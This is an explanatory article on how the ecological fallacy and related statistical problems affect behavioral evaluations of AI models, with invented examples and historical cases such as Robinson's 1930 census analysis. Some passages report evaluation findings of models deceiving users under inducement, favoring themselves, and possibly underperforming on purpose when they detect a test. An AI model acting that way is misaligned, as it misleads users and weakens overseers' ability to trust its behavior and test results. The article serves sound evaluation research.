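# Correlations across AI models and across individual responses: the ecological fallacy in behavioral evaluations

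## What behavioral evaluations score and what they average

A behavioral evaluation tests how an AI model tends to act. Researchers put a language model into a situation, often a made-up workplace with files, colleagues and a deadline, and check whether it lies, flatters the user, cheats on the task or does something else they count as misbehavior. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from a capability, which is what it can do. Developers and government institutes use such tests to compare models, usually by averages, such as one number per model for lying and another for skill. Even if the two averages rise together across models, skill and lying may not go together in individual outputs. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring a pattern in individual outputs from the averages alone.

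### From a prompt to a dot

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model plays an office assistant whose manager wants last quarter's sales total by noon. The prompt names a spreadsheet, but when the model tries to open it, the tool returns a "no such file" error. Each run of the model on this prompt produces one response, which may be a single written answer or the whole record of an agent's messages and tool calls. In the first run, the model reports that the file is missing, and in the second, it reports a made-up sales total of $4.2 million.

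Another language model, the judge model, uses a written rubric to score each response for deception from 1 to 10. It gives the honest run a 1 and the made-up total an 8. Each model runs 50 prompts of this kind four times each, and the evaluators average its 200 scores. Suppose five models have average deception scores of 2.0, 2.2, 2.6, 3.4 and 5.0, and the same models, in that order, got 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent correct on a mathematics benchmark. The evaluators make a scatter plot with the benchmark score on the horizontal axis and average deception on the vertical one. Its five dots, which summarize 1,000 responses, rise from left to right.

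Real evaluations work in much the same way. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes scenarios for a chosen trait, plays them out with the model under test and has a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. It reports results for 16 models on four traits, including sabotage and a form of sycophancy, with 300 transcripts per model for each trait. That makes 4,800 scores per trait, and the published chart has 16 bars. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, scores every conversation on several traits at once. Its pilot covered 14 models and 111 scenarios, and the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has 38 scoring dimensions and over 170 scenarios. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a judge model label each agent run deceptive or not. It takes the share of deceptive runs as each tested model's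 deception rate and plots the rates of nine models against their benchmark scores.

The way evaluators summarize scores can change which model looks worse. The bars in Bloom show the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. If one model has four scores of 6 and another has scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10, the first looks worse by average score (6 against 3.25) but better by the share at 7 or above (0 percent against 25 percent). Anthropic calls the reduction of behavior to metrics "inherently reductive" and recommends reading transcripts alongside the numbers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. They say aggregate scores are hard to interpret because benchmarks duplicate one another and because models may underperform on purpose when they detect a test.

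### What a correlation measures

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. It is positive if high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, and negative if high values of one tend to come with low values of the other. Its size, ignoring the sign, ranges from 0 when there is no such pattern to 1 when the pattern has no exceptions. The size doesn't depend on how steep the pattern is. If deception rose only slightly from each model to the next, but perfectly evenly, the correlation would still be 1.

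Pearson's coefficient, the most common kind, measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient, often written ρ, replaces every value with its rank and then correlates the ranks, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. In the invented plot, the orders agree completely, so Spearman's coefficient is 1, but Pearson's is 0.93 because the dots curve upward, with the last model far above the rest. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical article, gives an example with a wider gap, in which one quantity always rises with the other but Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78. One or two outliers can also change Pearson's coefficient a great deal. Comparisons of language models mostly use ranks because benchmark scores flatten out as they near 100 percent, which makes the relations between them curve.

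The research group Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of capability benchmarks, so models that do well on one mostly do well on another. The correlation is much lower between alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of these evaluations.

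Both figures depend on the panel, meaning the set of models compared. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering models from many different years tend to correlate more, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost anything. Small panels can also produce large correlations by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between two safety scores, one for recognizing harmless agent records as harmless and one for not carrying out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

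### Units inside units

The thousand responses in the invented evaluation fall into groups, and those groups fall into larger groups, so the responses are not a thousand independent observations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this nested structure as typical of advanced AI evaluations.

At the bottom is the response. Four runs of one model on one prompt can come out differently, since language models choose their words partly at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question *i* as

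*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless repeats and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of the particular run. The luck is greater on some prompts than on others. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, scenarios that nearly always or nearly never brought out the behavior gave steady scores, while those in the middle could tip either way.

Responses can also be grouped by prompt. Responses to the missing-spreadsheet prompt share its deadline and its manager, so they resemble one another more than responses to different prompts do. Prompts can come in batches, as when a reading test has several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for such batches tripled the margin of error on one popular benchmark. If every model gets the same 50 prompts, a prompt, unlike the other units, does not belong to any one model, and each response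 is grouped by both model and prompt.

The next levels above the response and the prompt are the model and its family, a line of related versions that often share training data and methods. Xu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates when given an inducement to do so. Sonnet deceived in 36.2 percent of tool-use tasks and 68.1 percent of coding tasks, and Opus in 36.0 and 64.4 percent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measures how similarly 17 models answer questions about images. The models' question-by-question records of right and wrong answers correlate at 0.67 on average for two models of the same family and at 0.53 for models of different families. The paper estimates that the 17 models provide about as much information as three independent models.

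The developer is the highest level of grouping. One company may have several model families and apply the same safety training to all of them. In the panel of Wang and colleagues, nine organizations supplied 22 models, and OpenAI alone supplied six. Leaving out a single organization could move the near-zero correlation of +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, so the pattern in a scatter plot with 18 points can depend on what one company did.

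### One set of responses, three correlations

Because responses are grouped by model, "the correlation between two traits" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the judge scores each response for boldness as well as deception. The table gives invented scores for three models with four responses each, boldness first and deception second.

| Model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Average |
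|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 |
| B | 4, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 3 | 6, 5 | 5, 4 |
| C | 6, 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 5 | 8, 7 | 7, 6 |

The model-level correlation, computed from the three pairs of averages in the last column, is 1, so the bolder the model, the more it deceives on average. The within-model correlation uses only the responses in one row. Model A's two bold responses score 1 and 3 for deception, and so do its two timid ones, so its within-model correlation is 0. It is also 0 for models B and C. The pooled correlation, which uses all twelve responses and ignores which model wrote them, is 0.73.

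All three figures are correct, but they describe different comparisons. One compares models, one compares responses from a single model, and the pooled figure blends the two. *Elliptical Insights* (2013), a paper on the geometry of statistical methods, draws the same distinction for any grouped data and shows that the three figures can differ in sign. The term "response-level correlation" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since the pooled and within-model figures are both calculated from individual responses.

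### Three questions about one plot

People bring at least three questions to a plot of misbehavior against capability, and each calls for different evidence.

A company that wants to know which assistant is riskier is right to compare averages, provided the prompts resemble the work it has in mind. The ranking can reverse when the prompts change. On the long tasks in DecepEval, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 percent of neutral cases and Claude Opus 5 in 58 percent, but with an inducement added, Grok 4.5 rose to nearly 100 percent and Claude Opus 5 to 83 percent. The company should also look at each model's own result rather than the trend across all models. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol have similar capability scores for long tasks, yet under inducement GLM 5.3-Flash deceived in 94 percent of them and GPT 5.6-Sol in 48 percent.

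Someone who has already deployed a model and can check only some of its responses needs to know which responses are riskier. Differences between models don't help, because every response comes from the same model. The checker needs something that varies from one response to the next and correlates with misbehavior within that model. For example, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with one inducement to deceive, then added as many as three more. Deception fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent and open refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent, perhaps because the extra inducements made the manipulation easier to spot. The model's benchmark scores stayed the same throughout, so they could not have predicted these changes. Similarly, in the table above, boldness perfectly identifies the worst model but doesn't help identify model C's worst responses.

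Developers planning a successor model ask what would happen if a given model became more capable. That question concerns a change in one model, but the dots on the plot are different models, with different training data, makers and safety training. The right kind of comparison changes something about a single model. Gupta and colleagues did this on a small scale when they let Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length before answering. Its tendency to favor itself in decisions went down, mostly because it more often declined to judge an option that involved itself. This comparison keeps the model the same, though longer reasoning is only a rough stand-in for greater capability.

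### Capability belongs to the model

Deception and boldness have a score for every response. Capability does not. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define a capability as an underlying property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, and they keep it apart from the properties of the tasks. The standard formula, from the theory behind school and aptitude tests, is

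P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the capability of the model, *b* the difficulty of the task, and *a* how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model of capability 1 succeeds 88 percent of the time on a task of difficulty −1 and 12 percent on a task of difficulty 3. A single failure may therefore be due to a weak model, a hard task or bad luck.

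In practice, the capability score usually comes from separate tests. Wang and colleagues gave each model 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 198 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and combined the results into one number per model. Xu and colleagues took published scores on other tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Individual responses in their deception tasks have no capability scores, because those scores were measured on different prompts.

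A single response has its own success or failure, length and quality. Researchers can correlate any of these with deception inside one model, and the result may be useful, but it concerns successful, long or polished responses and not capable models. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a judge model sees one correct solution and rates the capability of the model that wrote it from 1 to 10. That rating is still an estimate of a property of the whole model, so if two solutions by the same model get a 5 and an 8, the estimates differ but the model's capability has not changed.

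A correlation with capability therefore comes from differences between models. Suppose models A, B and C in the table of twelve responses have benchmark scores of 40, 60 and 80. All four of model A's responses then have a capability of 40, so capability cannot correlate with anything within that model. An analyst can copy each model's benchmark score onto all of its responses and compute a pooled correlation with deception, which comes to 0.85, but the twelve rows still contain only three different values of capability.

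## The ecological fallacy

In the table of models A, B and C, the bolder models deceive more on average. An analyst who sees only the averages might conclude that a model's bolder responses are also its more deceptive ones, which is false for all three models. This inference from averages to individuals is the ecological fallacy. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?*, a commentary in epidemiology, quotes Gail and Benichou (2001), who define the fallacy as the mistaken assumption that an association between two group-level variables equals the association between the same variables in individuals. The word "ecological" refers to places, because the groups in the early studies were mostly residents of a district or state.

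The fallacy is using the averages to answer a question about individual responses, even if the averages themselves are free of error. An analyst who has further evidence, such as the individual scores, can draw a conclusion about responses without committing the fallacy. Without such evidence, the conclusion may still be true, but only by luck.

### Districts, states and the 1930 census

In *Individuals are not small groups, II*, Kurz (2019) recounts how the psychologist Edward L. Thorndike described the problem in 1939. Thorndike invented data for the residents of twelve city districts, giving each resident an IQ and a number of rooms per person at home. The correlation between the two was exactly 0 within every district. In Kurz's reconstruction of the data, it is 0.45 across all residents and 0.91 between the district averages. Someone who saw only the averages would find an almost perfect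 relationship between IQ and living space, even though the two were uncorrelated among residents of the same district.

The sociologist W. S. Robinson made the problem famous with real data. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, lists studies of voting, crime, school attendance and birth rates that correlated figures for whole areas. Robinson argued that the purpose of these studies was to learn about individuals, and that they used areas only because data on individuals were unavailable. The 1930 US census made it possible to compare the two approaches, because it showed how many of the 97 million people aged ten and over were illiterate, and how many of those were Black or born abroad. Robinson first correlated illiteracy with each of these two traits across individuals, recording each trait as present or absent. Robinson then repeated the calculation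 with percentages for the 48 states, and for the Census Bureau's nine groups of states.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Sixteen percent of Black people were illiterate, against 3 percent of everyone else. The correlation among individuals is still weak, since most Black people could read and most illiterate people were not Black. The figure for divisions has the right sign but makes the relation look more than four times as strong. For foreign birth even the sign is wrong. Ten percent of immigrants were illiterate, against 3 percent of people born in the country, yet states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. (Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found in 2011 that the state-level data contained errors. They corrected −0.526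 to −0.46, so the reversal stands.)

The percentages of an area's residents who are Black and who are illiterate don't show how many are both. In New England, 76,000 residents were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 76,000 illiterate Black residents, and the census counted about 4,000. Similarly, if 60 of a model's 200 responses are bold and 40 are deceptive, anywhere from 0 to 40 could be both.

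The correlation for foreign birth changes sign because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Robinson's counts fit this explanation. Illiteracy was 2.7 percent in New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific coast taken together. It was 5.8 percent in the rest of the country, which included the South, where few immigrants lived.

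In a hypothetical northern state, 30 percent of residents are immigrants. Eight percent of the immigrants and 1 percent of the natives cannot read, so the overall illiteracy rate is 3.1 percent. In a hypothetical southern state, 2 percent of residents are immigrants. Twelve percent of the immigrants and 7 percent of the natives cannot read, so the overall rate is 7.1 percent. Immigrants are more likely than natives to be illiterate in both states, but the state with more immigrants has less than half the illiteracy rate of the other.

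Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot validly stand in for individual ones, and gave an equation linking the two. Another sociologist, Hanan Selvin, coined the name "ecological fallacy" in a 1958 paper on Émile Durkheim's *Suicide*. Durkheim's 1897 research suggested that mainly Protestant areas had higher suicide rates than mainly Catholic ones. The extra suicides might have been among Protestants, but Catholics living as a minority among Protestants could have produced the same rates. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes Hubert and Wainer, who credit Selvin with the label and Thorndike with the earlier idea.

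In these examples the individuals are people and the groups are places. With language models, the individuals are responses and each group is all the responses from one model. Psychologists get data with the same structure when they measure each of many people repeatedly. Kurz takes an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker and simulates 50 people who each type on 50 occasions. Across people, speed and typos correlate at about −0.70, as they would if practiced typists were both faster and more accurate. Within each person the correlation is around +0.3, because people make more mistakes when they hurry. An employer who wants fewer typos should therefore prefer to hire fast typists, but telling a new typist to speed up would tend to produce more typos.

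### Simpson's paradox, division and the reverse error

The ecological fallacy is easy to confuse with related problems, but one invented data set is enough to tell them apart. In it, models P and Q each write 100 responses, some long and some short, and a judge model marks each response as deceptive or honest.

| Model | Deceptive among long responses | Deceptive among short responses | Deceptive overall |
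|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 52 of 100 |
| Q | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 18 of 100 |
| Both | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 70 of 200 |

Model P writes mostly long responses and deceives in 52 percent of its responses overall, while model Q writes mostly short ones and deceives in 18 percent. A reader who knows only these figures would commit the ecological fallacy by concluding that each model deceives more often when it writes at length. Both models in fact deceive more often in their short responses.

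Simpson's paradox is a pattern in the data, whether or not anyone draws a conclusion from it. Across models P and Q together, long responses are deceptive more often than short ones, but within each model they are deceptive less often. Kurz calls the ecological fallacy "something of a special case" of Simpson's paradox. That fits the typing example, but either can occur without the other. In Robinson's data, the relation doesn't disappear or reverse in every subgroup, because Black residents were more often illiterate in all four of the divisions whose counts Robinson prints. Someone who took 0.946 for the correlation among individuals would still commit the fallacy. An evaluator who publishes the whole table for P and Q reports a Simpson's paradox without committing the fallacy.

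The fallacy of division is inferring that a part has a property because the whole has it. For example, "P is a deceptive model, so this response from P is deceptive" would be wrong for 48 of P's 100 responses. The textbook appendix *Ecological fallacy* also counts this as an ecological fallacy, though an easy one to spot, as in "most people like Star Wars, so Sally likes Star Wars." This error involves only one trait, whereas the one Robinson described carries over a relation between two traits from groups to individuals.

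Epidemiologists call the opposite error, inferring a pattern across groups from a pattern across individuals, the individualistic or atomistic fallacy. Within both P and Q, short responses are more deceptive than long ones. Yet Q writes four times as many short responses as P and deceives about a third as often. An evaluator who looked only at the pattern within each model could wrongly expect Q to deceive more. A team that tests a single model in detail runs this risk when it uses its findings to predict how other models will rank.

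### What counts as one model

Robinson's correlations with illiteracy were stronger for divisions than for states, in both rows of the table. Gehlke and Biehl had noticed in 1934 that larger areas tend to give larger correlations. More generally, results calculated from areas depend on how the areas are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning* distinguishes differences of scale, where small units nest inside larger ones, from differences of zoning, where the number of units stays the same but the boundaries move.

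Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, points out that the Census Bureau splits the United States into nine divisions and the Environmental Protection Agency splits it into ten regions, so the same national data give different results on the two maps. Even a simple average can change. In Wong's figures for Washington, D.C., the non-white share of the population averages 72 percent across census tracts and 56 percent across zip codes, compared with 69 percent for the whole city.

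The choice of grouping can matter far more for a correlation. In the 1970s the geographer Stan Openshaw took the 99 counties of Iowa and correlated the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote with the share of residents over 65. He then merged the counties into larger zones in many different ways. Some groupings gave a correlation close to −1 and others a correlation close to +1, even though the county data were the same.

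Evaluators of language models make a similar choice when they decide what to plot as a separate point. A developer may sell one model in several sizes, offer several settings for how long it reasons, and release updated versions every few months. Suppose model A scores 60 on a benchmark and averages 5 for deception, and model B scores 70 and averages 4. Model C has three reasoning settings, and from shortest to longest they score 70, 80 and 90 on the benchmark and average 2, 4 and 6 for deception. The correlation between capability and deception is negative if C's settings are averaged into one point, but positive if each setting is plotted separately.

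| Treatment of model C | Dots on the plot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| one dot for the average of its settings | 3 | −0.87 |
| one dot for each setting | 5 | 0.38 |
| one dot for its highest setting only | 3 | 0.65 |

Any of the three could appear in a published comparison, and a reader who saw only one could not know about the others. Advice from Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, applies well here. Researchers should justify their choice of unit by theory or, as a second-best option, check whether the result holds across several groupings.

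Whether to count each setting of a model as a separate unit depends on the question. For a company deciding which setting to deploy, each one is a separate unit because behavior can differ between settings. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, favored itself less when it reasoned for longer. But if the question is whether developers who build stronger models also build more deceptive ones, C's settings are three measurements of one trained model, and plotting them as three points gives one company's choices three times the weight of any other's.

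Different sizes of a model are harder to classify. A developer may train each size separately but use much the same data and safety training for all of them, so they are neither copies nor independent cases. An updated version can be a slightly adjusted model or a new one under an old name, or something in between, and readers can't tell which from the version number. The practical course is to compute the correlation under each reasonable rule for counting sizes and updates, and publish all the results. If they range from −0.87 to 0.65, the plot can't support a general claim about capable models.

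### Relations that belong to the group

Robinson's article led many researchers to distrust group data altogether, but objections came quickly. The sociologist Herbert Menzel replied in 1950 that a correlation between areas need not be a substitute for one between individuals, because researchers may want to know about the areas themselves. Some of these correlations have no individual version. For example, researchers can correlate the number of doctors per resident with the infant death rate across counties, but they can't do the same across individuals because the doctors and the infants are different people.

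Schwartz (1994), in *The Fallacy of the Ecological Fallacy*, accepts the evidence that correlations at the two levels differ, but treats the fallacy as an ordinary problem of validity that studies of individuals can also have. A variable that describes a group can also add information that no individual variable holds. For example, a person's own income and the average income of their neighborhood might both affect that person's health. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, say that warnings about the ecological fallacy have led to a belief in "individualistic primacy", meaning that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth. The table for P and Q shows why that belief goes too far. Length can help a checker decide which of P's responses to read first, but the largest difference in the table is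 between the two models.

The census data support this objection. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) modeled illiteracy in 1930 at both the individual and state levels. The individual variables were race and foreign birth, and the state variable was the presence of Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools by race. The mix of people in each state did not account for the large differences in illiteracy between states. Once the model allowed for those differences, the individual-level associations of illiteracy with race and foreign birth became considerably weaker. According to Harvard Medical School's account of the study, states with legal segregation had higher illiteracy among both white and Black residents, with a stronger effect on Black residents. The individual correlation of 0.203 is calculated correctly, but it does not show that state laws mattered.

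This reanalysis does not justify inferring individual relationships from averages, because Subramanian and colleagues could separate the two levels only by using counts by race and birthplace within each state. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted by Harvard Medical School, gives an example in which both levels matter. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won a higher share of the vote in regions where more of the residents were Black, but surveys showed that Black voters were less likely to vote for him. Firebaugh infers that other voters must have been more likely to choose Wallace if they lived in those regions. The regional pattern was real and gave some evidence about the effect of living there, but anyone who used it to guess how Black people voted would have been badly wrong.

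A developer's safety training can affect every response a model gives, in some ways like a state's school law can affect every student in the state. Comparing the responses of one finished model with one another therefore won't reveal the training's overall effect. That requires comparing different models, or versions of one model before and after the training. Other questions about groups include whether models with downloadable weights deceive more often than those without, and whether newer models deceive less than older ones. In these cases both variables describe whole models, so averages are the right data, though a pattern between averages does not by itself identify a cause.

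Whether the more capable models in this panel deceive more often is also a question about groups. A single response has no capability score, so the correlation between capability and deception rates, like the one between doctors and infant deaths, is not a substitute for a correlation among responses. An evaluator can report it as a fact about those models without committing the ecological fallacy, but would commit it by using the correlation to predict that a model's most polished or most successful responses will be its deceptive ones.

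Correlations between two traits call for more care, because each response can have a score for both. If models that flatter more also lie more, something in training may encourage both traits. But the models' averages cannot establish that flattering responses are more likely to contain lies. The sociologists Robinson criticized had no data on individuals to check such a claim. Evaluators of language models usually have scores for individual responses, because they calculated the averages from those scores.

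## Correlations between models, within models and in pooled responses

An evaluator who has the individual scores can compute the model-level, within-model and pooled correlations between two traits. An exact equation connects the three and shows how a model-level correlation of 0.80 and a pooled correlation close to zero can both be correct.

### Splitting the covariance

Covariance measures whether two traits rise and fall together. To compute it, we multiply each response's deviations from the overall averages of the two traits, then average these products over all responses. Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two traits' standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread.

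Each distance has two parts. One is the distance from the overall average to the model's average, and the other is the distance from the model's average to the response. In the table of twelve responses from models A, B and C, the overall averages are 5 for boldness and 4 for deception. Model C averages 7 and 6, and its last response scores 8 and 7. That response is 3 points above the overall average on both traits: 2 points because model C scores high, and 1 point because the response scores high for model C. The product of its distances is

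(2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9

The 4 comes entirely from model C's averages and the 1 entirely from the response's position within model C. The two 2s mix the levels, but they drop out of the total. A model's responses lie as far above its average, taken together, as they lie below it, so the mixed terms for each model add up to zero. This leaves

total covariance = covariance between model averages + covariance within models

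where each model counts in proportion to its number of responses. For the twelve responses, the covariance is 2.67 between models and 0 within them.

A trait's variance is its covariance with itself, so it splits in the same way. Boldness and deception both have a variance of 2.67 between models and 1 within them. The between-model share, *B*, is the first part divided by the total, or 73 percent for both traits. The standard deviation between models is therefore √*B* times the total standard deviation, and the one within models is √(1 − *B*) times the total. Writing each covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations, and then dividing by the total standard deviations, gives

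pooled r = √(Bx·By) · r_between + √((1 − Bx)(1 − By)) · r_within

Here Bx and By are the between-model shares of the two traits. For the table, the equation gives 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73, which matches the pooled correlation computed directly from the twelve responses.

The equation appears in Robinson's 1950 article on illiteracy, rearranged to give the correlation between areas. Robinson presented it as a basic equation of the analysis of covariance, a standard set of methods for grouped data. Bliese, in *Multilevel Models in R*, a manual for statistical software, calls it the covariance theorem. (Readers who look it up in the lecture slides by Snijders (2009), in *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis*, will find the two correlations on the right-hand side swapped, but the numbers in the slides fit the version given here.)

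### From 0.80 to 0.03

Suppose a larger evaluation finds that 20 percent of the variance in boldness and 10 percent of the variance in deception lies between models. The model-level correlation is +0.80, and the within-model correlation is −0.10. Then

pooled r = √(0.20 × 0.10) × 0.80 + √(0.80 × 0.90) × (−0.10) = 0.113 − 0.085 = 0.028

The pooled correlation is about +0.03. Most of the variance in both traits lies within models, so the within-model correlation gets a weight of 0.85 and the model-level correlation only 0.14. With these weights, the weak negative correlation within models almost cancels the strong positive correlation between models. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that boldness and deception are unrelated.

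Real data can show a gap of similar size. Bliese's manual analyzes the working hours and well-being of 7,382 people in 99 groups. The correlation between hours and well-being is −0.71 for group averages, −0.11 within groups and −0.16 in the pooled data. Only 14 percent of the variance in hours and 6 percent of the variance in well-being lies between groups, so the group-level correlation contributes just −0.06 to the pooled figure and the within-group correlation contributes −0.10.

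The share of variance due to the choice of model depends on what the evaluators score. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found much larger shares than those in the invented evaluation: 41 percent for the originality of answers and 51 percent for the number of ideas in them. If boldness and deception had shares that large, the same correlations of +0.80 between models and −0.10 within them would give a pooled correlation of 0.31. Two evaluations can therefore have very different pooled correlations even if their between-model and within-model correlations are the same.

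Capability does not vary within a model, so its between-model share is 100 percent and the second term of the equation disappears. The pooled correlation is therefore the model-level correlation multiplied by √By. If the model-level correlation between capability and deception is 0.80 and deception's between-model share is 10 percent, the pooled correlation is only 0.25, because deception also varies within models.

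The within-model correlation in the equation is a single number for the whole panel, and it can hide large differences between models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to behave and then, in the same conversation, gave them tasks that tested honesty, sycophancy, risk-taking and implicit bias. They repeated this under 54 conditions per model, varying the settings and system prompts. The correlation between stated intentions and behavior within a model averaged +0.25. It was +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an evaluator who used the average to predict Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior would get the direction wrong.

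### Why averaging strengthens a correlation

A response's score is the model's long-run average (its average over endless responses) plus that response's deviation from it. The deviation reflects the prompt and random variation in both the run and the judge model's scoring. When evaluators average *n* responses, the long-run average stays the same, but high and low deviations partly cancel. If single scores have a total variance of 1 and the long-run averages have a variance of *B*, the deviations have a variance of 1 − *B*. Averaging *n* independent responses reduces the variance from deviations to (1 − *B*)/*n*.

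The reliability of the mean is the part of its variance that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = *B* / (*B* + (1 − *B*)/*n*) = *nB* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*B*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is longer. In another data set in Bliese's manual, 17 percent of the variance in reported working hours lies between groups. One person's answer is therefore a poor guide to the group's average, but with about 55 people per group, the averages have a reliability of 0.92.

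Random error weakens a correlation, an effect called attenuation, because it adds to the spread of both traits without adding to their covariance. When the errors in the two traits are unrelated, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times √(Rx·Ry), where Rx and Ry are the reliabilities of the two traits. Averaging raises the reliabilities and so undoes most of the weakening.

Suppose that both traits have a between-model share of 5 percent, that their true model-level correlation is 0.70, and that they are uncorrelated within models. Single responses then correlate at 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. A model's mean over 300 responses has a reliability of 15/15.95, or 0.94, so the means correlate at 0.94 × 0.70, or about 0.66.

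| Responses per model | Reliability of the mean | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The models and their behavior are the same in every row. The correlation grows nearly twentyfold from the first row to the last only because the averages become less noisy. Two evaluations of the same models can therefore produce correlations of 0.24 and 0.66 because one used 10 responses per model and the other used 300.

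The formula assumes that the 300 responses are independent, but 60 prompts with five runs each provide less information than 300 different prompts. The formula also covers only random error. If a judge model gives longer answers higher scores on both traits, for instance, that error does not cancel out.

Part of the random error comes from the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two judge models scored the same responses 50 times. Random error made up 23 percent of the variance in single scores from GPT-4.1-mini and 42 percent in those from GPT-4o-mini. If the scores for both traits were as noisy as GPT-4o-mini's, with independent errors, a true correlation of 0.50 between single responses would be measured as 0.29. A low response-level correlation may therefore partly reflect the judge's inconsistency. Model averages are much less affected. When Bliese simulated grouped data and lowered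 the reliability of individual measurements from 1 to 0.70, the within-group correlation shrank from −0.12 to −0.08, but the correlation between group averages shrank only from −0.74 to −0.70.

Averaging does not by itself strengthen a correlation. Bliese randomly assigned the 7,382 people to 99 artificial groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlation between the group averages varied widely from one shuffle to the next, but its mean was −0.16, the same as the pooled correlation. Random groups do not differ systematically, so averaging shrinks the covariance and the variances by the same proportion and leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation between the real groups' averages was −0.71 because hours and well-being differed systematically between those groups and the differences were strongly related.

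A correlation within models can also leak into the averages, because the deviations don't cancel completely. The expected correlation between means follows the same equation as the pooled correlation, with reliabilities in place of between-model shares:

expected r between means = √(Rx·Ry) · r_between + √((1 − Rx)(1 − Ry)) · r_within

The correlation within groups distorts the correlation between group averages most when groups are small. Snijders analyzed 260 bank employees in 31 work groups, about eight per group, and compared their control over their work with their symptoms of poor psychological health. The correlation was −0.19 within groups and +0.31 between the groups' averages, but Snijders estimated the true correlation between groups at +0.67. The observed correlation was lower because averages of eight people are noisy, especially for symptoms, which differed little between groups,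 and the negative correlation within groups lowered it further.

With 300 responses per model, the within-model correlation has almost no effect on the correlation between model means. If the within-model correlation in the last example were 0.50 instead of 0, the correlation across individual responses would rise from 0.035 to 0.51, but the expected correlation between the means would rise only from 0.66 to 0.69. Nobody could tell the two cases apart on a scatter plot of model averages. Averaging more responses per model makes the plot more accurate about differences between models but less informative about the correlation within any of them.

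### Is the higher figure inflated?

Researchers often call correlations between averages inflated. Klein and Kozlowski (2000), writing about research on organizations, warn that they are "generally inflated estimates of lower level relationships". On this view, someone who reads a correlation of 0.66 on a chart will be badly misled if they expect a similar one across single responses, where it is 0.035.

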